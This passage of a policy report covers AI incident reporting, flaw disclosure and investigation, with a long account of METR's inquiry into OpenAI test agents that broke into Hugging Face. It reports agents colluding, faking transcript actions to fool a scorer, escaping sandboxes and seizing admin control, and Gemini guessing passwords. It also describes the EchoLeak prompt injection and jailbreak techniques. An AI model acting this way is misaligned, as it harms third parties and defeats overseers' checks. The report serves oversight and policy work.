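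These figures do not show that companies respond less when everyone knows who they are. An unknown developer cannot issue a statement, so the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from other people, such as victims and legislators. At a New Jersey high school, for example, fake nude images of students led parents to organise, the police to investigate and members of Congress to reintroduce a bill. The figures suggest that people demand new laws when they have nobody to hold responsible.

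The researchers also suggest that large technology companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it launched an investigation within a month. The claim is plausible but rests on very few cases.

### Why the counts follow attention

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. AI use grew quickly over that period, so harm may well have grown too. But journalists also wrote more about AI, and the count depends on what they cover and what people then submit. Almost all the reports are in English. A wrongful arrest is more likely to make the news than a hundred slightly unfair loan decisions, and a harm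 nobody has noticed will not appear. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the true number is probably higher, and that the totals for past years can change as editors add old cases.

The editors' research also affects the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news and then work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. In the previous quarter, he had run similar searches across the Balkans to find cases that English-language media had missed. Such searches make the database more complete but less useful for measuring trends.

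McGregor originally expected the number of reports about an incident to indicate how much interest it attracted. Richards and colleagues found that the number often depended on one person's persistence. One prolific contributor described looking for articles until new ones added nothing or time ran out.

Expressing incidents as a share of all AI news does not solve the problem. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI coverage. That share could fall without AI becoming any safer, for instance if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* more cautiously tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. A regulator could use this to see what worries the public, but would need other data to decide whether chatbots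 or robotaxis do more harm.

### The CVE list and the 90-day custom

Cybersecurity specialists share problems without waiting for an incident. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, run by the non-profit MITRE with US government funding, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. The flaw numbered CVE-2021-44228, for example, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers through Log4j, a free component of many programs. A hospital's security team could search for that number to see which of its products needed an update, and companies could be sure they were discussing the same flaw.

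McGregor partly modelled the AI Incident Database on the CVE list. That list had 141,076 entries when he described it in 2020. The organisers of both collections number the entries and leave others to add severity scores or analysis. A flaw can get a CVE number before anyone has exploited it, whereas the AI Incident Database usually records things that have already gone wrong.

Companies typically get 90 days to fix a reported flaw, as the AI Verify Foundation notes. If a researcher reports one on 1 March, the company has until 30 May. The company can publish the flaw sooner if the fix is ready, but if it does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway. Publication lets users protect themselves but also informs attackers, so the company has a strong reason to meet the deadline.

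AI researchers have already followed this custom. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it sometimes broke off and reproduced text from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the finding on 28 November, 90 days later.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

There is less agreement on where an outsider should report a flaw that is not a conventional security problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue people who tested in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other developers and the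 companies that build on their models.

The coordination centre would be the biggest improvement over reporting flaws to a single company. If an outside researcher found that the hospital chatbot ignored patients' ages, the firm could fix its search. But if the researcher found that the underlying model confused adult and child doses, dozens of other medical products might have the same problem. The researcher would not know which ones, and the model's developer might have no reason to tell all their makers.

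Some developers pay for reports through bug bounties. OpenAI's programme offered up to $20,000 when it opened in April 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Bounties attract skilled people to problems that a company already considers important. A nurse who notices a wrong dose, or a researcher who finds that a model treats some job applicants unfairly, may have found an equally serious problem that no bounty covers.

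### Where the software analogy fails

A software company can often remove a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but AI developers cannot usually edit a model so precisely. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from repeating a word forever, but the memorised text would remain in the model, and somebody else might extract it with a different request. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguished between blocking one attack and fixing the weakness behind it.

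A fix may also make a failure rarer without eliminating it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about children's medicines, and further training reduces this to 0.1%. If people ask a million such questions a month, they will still get 1,000 dangerous answers. A CVE entry can list the version in which a company fixed the flaw, but an entry for this model would need to give the failure rate before and after the fix and explain how it was measured.

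Flaws can also recur in other companies' models. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to create strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on models from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally on Anthropic's. A researcher who tells only one developer about such an attack leaves the others exposed for 90 days, after which they learn of it from the publication at the same time as attackers.

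Cybersecurity has faced some of these problems before. Researchers told chip makers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in mid-2017, but the public did not hear of them until January 2018, because several companies needed time to prepare and no simple update could fully fix the chips. Such cases are exceptional for software but may be normal for AI. Developers of open models also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

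The 90-day custom could still work with some changes. Whoever receives a report could warn other developers within days, and the public could learn of the flaw after 90 days whether or not a complete fix existed. If models were still vulnerable, the researcher could leave out the exact text of the attack. Hospitals and other deployers would then know to take precautions, but the public report wouldn't give everyone a working method.

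### Exchange between companies

Publishing is a slow way to warn a competitor, and companies may not want to publish at all. The information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that Singapore's framework uses as a model deal with this by sharing reports only with their members. A bank that detects a new kind of attack can send the details to its centre, which removes the bank's name and alerts the others. Many centres label each report to show with whom recipients may share it. In 1998, the United States government began encouraging industries to set up such centres, and finance, healthcare and many other sectors now have them.

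Frontier AI developers have a similar arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A few months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share warnings of security threats across critical infrastructure.

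When OpenAI's models first reached the open internet from a test in May 2026, a private exchange could have let OpenAI warn other developers early, without publishing a weakness it had not yet repaired. Those developers could then have checked their own sandboxes. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise that the event was important.

Confidentiality also makes such an exchange hard to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether members send serious warnings or only trivial ones. No Chinese company belonged to the forum when its members signed the agreement, although the same flaws may well exist in Chinese open models that companies around the world use. Hospitals would not receive the forum's warnings either, unless somebody passed them on to the health sector's own centre.

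McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident databases and share the data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that this has not happened in eight years, and mainly blames the fear of lawsuits. He notes that many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm". He advises governments to start with security incidents, since they already know how to share that kind of data and companies object less. That would be a good start for break-outs, but it would leave out the morphine case, which involved no attack.

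### Three designs for a shared database

| Design | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | AI Incident Database, CVE list | Anyone can search the entries and check them | Companies volunteer few details about harm, and details of an unfixed flaw can help attackers |
| Members only | ISACs, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Companies can share technical warnings quickly | Outsiders learn little and cannot check how much members share |
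| Government-held, with published summaries | California's incident reports | The law can require reports that companies would rather keep private | Summaries may be too late or too vague to prevent the next incident |

A government database may also benefit responsible companies. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good official statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible companies for harm caused by the least responsible one. Like crash counts, these statistics would need to account for how much people use each product.

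Public databases are the easiest of the three to start, but they need steady funding. Readers of the AI Incident Database are asked to donate. Even the CVE programme, which security teams worldwide depend on, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. Officials extended its government contract just before it was due to expire.

No single design would work for all the incidents described so far. If forty hospitals use a faulty chatbot, the warning should be public, because there may be no complete list of those hospitals. The details of how an agent escaped its sandbox should go to other developers first. A company that hides a death will not report it to either kind of database unless the law requires it to. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws a similar conclusion from other industries and recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

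The three kinds of database would be much more useful together if they shared incident numbers, as security companies share CVE numbers. A government office could assign a number when it received the first report of an incident. Developers could then use that number to exchange technical details in private, and a public entry could list it with a short description. Researchers could tell when a news story and an official summary described the same event and avoid counting it twice.

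## What a report contains and how an incident is investigated

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it or give it a number. The first report has to be short enough to write quickly, and most of the explanation comes later, if anyone investigates.

### How incidents come to light

Developers learn of incidents from automatic monitors and from people, such as users, customers and outside researchers. A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of production incidents, or failures in live services, in generative AI cloud services. The study could count only known incidents, so monitors probably miss a larger share than this figure suggests. For example, if people reported 383 of 1,000 known incidents and another 200 went unnoticed, monitors would have missed 583 of 1,200, or almost half. The incidents studied also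 probably include many outages, which are much easier to detect automatically than a wrong dose of morphine.

Making the monitors more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and ten of them contain a dangerous answer. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send staff about 10,000 alerts a day, nine of them real. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and recheck the settings after every major change to the system.

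They also compared the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and about half had a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The companies may do more in practice than they publish.

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, noticed it before OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between when the agents first misbehaved and when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

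### The fields of a report

Sidhu and colleagues offer a template for reporting AI incidents in stages. The office that receives the first report gives it a number, which the reporter uses on every later report. The reporter marks each date and number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The description of what the system did must leave out explanations, which go in a separate section on suspected causes.

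Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for compulsory reporting, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, has five components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. It requires much of the same information, plus more technical documents, such as the developer's published description of the model. It also includes how often the harm occurs and whether it can be undone, which a reporter may not know at first.

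Most fields in the two proposals have one version that someone can fill in on the first day and another that needs an investigation.

| Field | On the first day | After an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | When someone noticed the problem, and a rough guess at when it began | When it really began, and when the system was working normally again |
| System | The product's name and what people were using it for | The exact model version, its tools and safeguards, and any other systems involved |
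| Behaviour | What the system visibly did | The full sequence of actions, from the logs |
| Harm | Who was affected and how | How many people, at what cost, and whether the harm is reversible |
| Cause | Suspicions, or "unknown" | An explanation that someone has tested |

In the morphine case, the hospital would probably enter the day of the nurse's question as the start date. Investigators would later move it back two weeks, to the update that broke the search. The correction would matter to other hospitals, because any of them could have received wrong doses during those two weeks.

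The template would be awkward for the nurse to fill in herself. It requires the model version, which she is unlikely to know, with no "unknown" option. It also requires her full name, which rules out anonymous reports. The list of harms has no entry for a near miss, so she would have to tick "other" and explain that the child was fine. These are further reasons to give the public a separate, shorter form.

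Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what reports are for. A report that only has to identify incidents worth investigating needs little more than the first-day answers. If the report has to explain the incident by itself, a long form will not help much, because the reporter often lacks the evidence. The European Commission's template for high-risk systems takes the first approach and leaves definite causes to the final report.

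### Tracing the cause of an agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to trace human error. It looks for a chain of causes from how a company built an agent, through the situation the agent was in, to the mistake it made.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt.

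Contextual factors are features of the particular case, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to label observable mistakes and do not assume that agents think as people do.

Sorting causes this way is useful because different people can fix different kinds of causes. A developer can retrain a model, while a deployer can take away a tool. The boundaries are not always clear. A badly written goal, for example, could be a system factor or a contextual one, and spending a week deciding which would be a waste of time.

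Finding the causes of an incident requires three kinds of evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include the less sensitive part of each and that companies keep the rest for investigators.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, without personal details | Every input and output of the model and the scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
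| System documentation and access | The exact version, its settings, and links to published documents | Training details, a log of every change, and a secure way to run the same version again |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, how it got access, and any errors |

The logs include the model's written reasoning, which can show that it misread an instruction or planned to cheat. But a model's stated reasoning does not always match what drove its actions. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating taught them to hide it. A developer that trains its models to write innocent-looking reasoning may therefore be destroying evidence it will later need.

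### EchoLeak as a worked example

In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Until Microsoft fixed it, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework using only public information. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox to which anyone could send messages. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway.

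These two errors need different fixes. If Copilot could not distinguish the sources of its instructions, Microsoft would need to mark untrusted text more clearly. If it could but followed the untrusted instructions anyway, better marking would achieve little. The email, the model's reasoning and the change log for the repair might show which error occurred. Outsiders had none of these, so they could not judge whether Microsoft had fixed the cause or only blocked one attack route.

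### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

Keeping more detailed logs helps a company's investigators learn more about an incident, but it also increases the amount of sensitive data that could be stolen. A complete log of a medical chatbot would contain the questions staff typed about their patients, and a log of a travel-booking agent might contain passport numbers.

Companies already limit what they keep. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it found a violation of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing unless the law requires it.

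A 30-day limit leaves little time to investigate. In the morphine case, the nurse asked her question two weeks after the faulty update. If the hospital then took three weeks to tell the developer, the developer would hear 35 days after the update, when it would already have deleted its logs of the first wrong answers. Hospitals are also among the customers most likely to want zero retention. The developer would then have no logs, and the hospital would need to keep its own.

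Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. Companies could keep logs longer where an incident would be more serious, for instance when an agent gives financial advice or uses someone's accounts. They also think strict conditions for zero retention could reduce misuse.

Removing names from the logs protects privacy only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. Removing more detail makes this kind of recovery harder, but it also makes the incident harder to reconstruct.

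The conflict is smaller for some of the most useful evidence. A record of software updates contains no patient information, and in the morphine case investigators would probably have found the faulty search faster from that record than from thousands of conversations. A sensible rule would require companies to keep change logs and model versions for years, delete most conversations after a month or two, and preserve everything relevant as soon as someone reports an incident.

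### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

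OpenAI had originally agreed to two days, but it invited the team back twice after they raised questions about the data. Their report changed considerably each time. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some of the same ones, covering almost every agent that had used the main message board. The team also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

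The investigation changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

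Ezell and colleagues' categories fit these findings well. The main contextual factor was that about 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, by the test designers' estimate, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. A shared software store that did not keep its users apart let the agents find one another. Their belief about the scorer was an error of understanding, while joining the attack was an error of decision, since they recognised that it was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

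The system factors are mostly missing. One OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted orders from strangers on a message board. METR could not investigate this because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

The findings on faked logs bear on whether the agents deceived their developer, which is a question under California law. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, all of them small tests as far as the team could see. When agents wrote down why they wanted to alter their transcripts, the aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents did not deceive the company, although the scorer was part of the company's own test.

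### What the investigation left open

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover the earlier message boards, which agents had used in training since May, or the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. They also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned repairs would work.

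That leaves many of the questions Arnold and Llerena listed in July without an independent answer. They had asked how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what safeguards OpenAI would use when it restarted testing. OpenAI published its own report the same day as METR's, but METR had not seen it in advance and did not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found gaps in what the company had disclosed.

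On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was glad that OpenAI had allowed the inquiry but complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The reader also asked why nobody was investigating how the agents had gained administrator control of OpenAI's systems. The complaint is fair, though it is mostly about the terms of the investigation, not METR's work within them.

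The evidence had weaknesses too. METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents to test how it behaved in similar situations, because OpenAI had taken the reasonable precaution of shutting it down and encrypting it. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that METR had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

Nobody could read all of it, since a single transcript often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The team relied on AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the attackers. These assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and an assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second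 assistant suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. It admits that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator that did not need companies' permission would have less reason to worry about this.

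### GovAI's proposals

Four of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief are about investigating incidents: who owns an agent, what records developers must keep, who investigates, and what happens afterwards.

GovAI wants more reliable attribution, meaning ways to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face could have warned OpenAI directly if it had known whose agents were in its servers. Labels would help identify agents that stay within their limits, but agents that break out are harder to trace. According to METR, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet through a machine rented by another company's customer, so their network address would probably have pointed to the wrong organisation. Developers would need to record what their agents send out and be ready to check those records when a victim contacts them.

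The brief also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The team had to reconstruct those times and could check its method against only 20 exact ones. Some transcripts had gaps, often because an agent's workspace had reset. A preservation rule could require developers to record the time of every action and keep a copy of the logs where agents cannot reach it. It should also require them to save evidence quickly. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control to alter it, although METR thinks significant changes are unlikely.

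GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and it points out that EU rules do not. Developers would then have to plan fixes, someone would check that they had made them, and other developers would be told what was learned. This goes further than US aviation rules, under which the NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

### Who should investigate

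The developer has to start any inquiry, because it has the logs and can stop the damage. It also has the strongest reason to keep the inquiry narrow. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. A contractor brings skills and a second opinion, but the client normally decides what the contractor examines.

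Unpaid outsiders are more independent, but their access depends on the company. Two recent reviews of Anthropic, neither of them an incident investigation, had very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave much deeper access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed.

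A full inquiry would need more than either company has offered. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a deeper inquiry, investigators might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take months, and companies have no obvious reason to volunteer for it after an embarrassing incident.

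A regulator can demand evidence and does not have to stay on friendly terms with the company it investigates. But the company's staff may say less to an agency that can fine their employer, and a regulator that ignored earlier warnings would be investigating itself. The EU's AI Office would also need more staff and the power to carry out inspections.

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. The case for one is stronger now. Because it could choose its own questions, it could have traced the Hugging Face attack back to the training runs in May and forward into OpenAI's own systems. It could also compare incidents across companies. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. A developer investigating only its own agents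 would not see what the incidents had in common.

The main objections to a new agency are practical. It would compete for staff with the companies it investigates, and it would hold secrets that rival companies and foreign governments want. It would also need a lot of computing power; METR's team used $400,000 worth in six days. Lawmakers would have to decide which incidents it investigates, or it could spend its time on minor ones, such as agents cheating on tests.

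These problems are a reason to create a small agency, perhaps with a few dozen permanent staff. It could have the legal power to freeze records, enter a developer's offices and set the scope of an inquiry, but not to impose fines. For the technical work it could hire organisations such as METR, which would then answer to the agency instead of the developer. The agency would also decide what to redact, after hearing the company's objections.

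Until such an agency exists, a law could fix the worst weakness of the OpenAI inquiry by letting an existing regulator appoint the outside investigators and write the questions they investigate.

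## Protection and penalties for those who report

Investigators can look into an incident only if somebody discloses it. A company that finds an incident in its own logs may be the only one that knows about it, and it has good reasons to keep quiet. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, with so many lawsuits and investigations that they are hard to track. Not all of them resulted from disclosed incidents. In one lawsuit he links to, Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of deceiving parents. But a company deciding whether to report an incident will notice the lawsuits and may not distinguish which ones resulted from disclosure.

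### What a company weighs

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent broke into a small firm's servers and did little damage. The figures here are invented. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $5 million: a $2 million regulatory penalty and $3 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same $5 million plus another $5 million for concealing the incident. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

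expected cost of silence = chance of discovery × (cost of the incident + penalty for concealment)

The expected cost of staying silent, averaged over many such cases, is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, which is much less than the cost of reporting.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | Silence |
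| A safe harbour waives the regulatory penalty for companies that report | $3 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | Silence |
| The chance of discovery rises to 40% | $5 million | 40% × $10 million = $4 million | Silence |
| Safe harbour and a 40% chance of discovery | $3 million | 40% × $10 million = $4 million | Reporting |
| The penalty for concealment rises to $50 million, with no other change | $5 million | 10% × $55 million = $5.5 million | Reporting |

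The safe harbour fails by itself because a company that reports an incident still faces lawsuits and lost customers, while one that conceals it is still unlikely to be discovered. A penalty for concealment can make up for weak detection only if it is very large, in this case more than $45 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, but the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover might be enough. However, heavy penalties might lead a company to monitor its agents less, since it cannot conceal an incident it doesn't know about.

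Real companies do not calculate this neatly. Some will report because they think it is right, or because they want regulators to trust them later. But the example leaves out that most of the benefit of reporting goes to others, which gives companies a reason to report too little. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI bore the burden of that disclosure, which showed its competitors where to look.

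Companies that conceal incidents may soon be more likely to be found out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This will make concealment riskier only if the auditors can see incident records and report them outside the company.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

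Developers had no clear duty to report most of the 2026 break-outs, so their record gives some idea of what companies disclose by choice.

| Incident | Time from discovery to disclosure | What prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | At most five days, from 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
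| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki | Weeks, until 5 September | Outside researchers had found the posts |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government system | About a month until OpenAI told the government | No known outside pressure |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | Nearly two months, from late July to 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |
| Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's website | At most about six weeks, from October to 13 November | No regulator; each organisation could expect the other to publish |

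Google's delay was the longest in the table. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Gemini broke into the companies in May during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it recognised that the companies were real.

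Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, and Google says it contacted the affected companies. The people who most needed to act therefore seem to have known before the public did, which makes the delay less serious. But Fischer and Presta point out that Google told the public only after the newspaper's inquiry. Nobody knows how long Google would have waited without it.

OpenAI published more than it had to. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Dempsey cites one account that puts the number of incidents across frontier developers in the tens of thousands. Most are presumably minor, but the companies choose which ones to describe, and outsiders cannot check those choices.

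OpenAI was also selective about which incidents it reported to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch write that it did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty may partly explain the selective reporting. OpenAI may also have been more willing to report incidents that were likely to become known anyway. It reported the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already announced, and the wiki case, which outsiders had found. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

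Companies sometimes come forward without being caught. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip within a couple of weeks of finding it. Still, GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. The public did not learn of them through a legal reporting system, although several jurisdictions had one.

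The Epoch AI case suggests an easier way to encourage disclosure. Trajectory Labs had given its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, so they searched for answers on Epoch AI's live website. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they recognised the copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

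Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory Labs admitted to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely attributes this openness to each side's certainty that the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. This incentive also depends on the victim noticing the intrusion and working out who caused it. Epoch AI studies AI, but a gym probably couldn't do either if an agent exploited its booking system.

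### Protections for the company

Different protections reduce different risks of reporting an incident. Confidentiality limits embarrassment and keeps technical details from competitors, but it does not protect a company from the agency that receives the report. California's SB 53 exempts reports from public-records law, which stops journalists and competitors from obtaining them through the agency.

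A bar on using reports as evidence addresses the risk of lawsuits. CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, keeps a company's report out of court, along with any document written solely to prepare it. Regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they got only from the report. Aviation's "use immunity" works similarly. The EU's code of practice offers much less protection. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still read the report and draw its own conclusions.

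An older American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, with one another and with the government, and it shields specified kinds of sharing from liability. A developer might rely on this law to warn others how its agent had broken into a server. If Congress let the law expire, the developer's lawyers would have a new reason to hesitate over such a warning.

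A reduced penalty rewards reporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. A trial makes sense because nobody knows how much more reporting a penalty waiver encourages than confidentiality alone, even in aviation, where people who report incidents have always had both.

The conditions for the discount would matter more than its size. A reasonable AI version would require a company to report an incident within, say, ten days of discovering it and before a journalist or victim had exposed it. The company would also have to tell the victims, preserve its logs and repair the fault. Google would have had to report in early August to qualify under that rule.

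### Protection for staff

An employee who reports an incident risks being fired, even if the company receives a waiver. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an OpenAI engineer had wanted to disclose the Hugging Face breach in July, they might have had to argue that it revealed a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because California officials thought the breach did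 not have to be reported. California's general whistleblower law might have helped, but mainly if the engineer believed that the company had broken some other law.

Proposals for new rules have similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework whose whistleblower provisions depend on the undefined term "severe risk". An employee deciding whether to speak up usually has to guess what such a term covers, without the legal advice a company can get, and may lose their job if they guess wrong.

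European law gives more protection to people who make an honest mistake. The EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who reasonably believed that their information was true and within the directive's scope. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Covering contractors matters for AI because outside firms such as Irregular run many of the tests.

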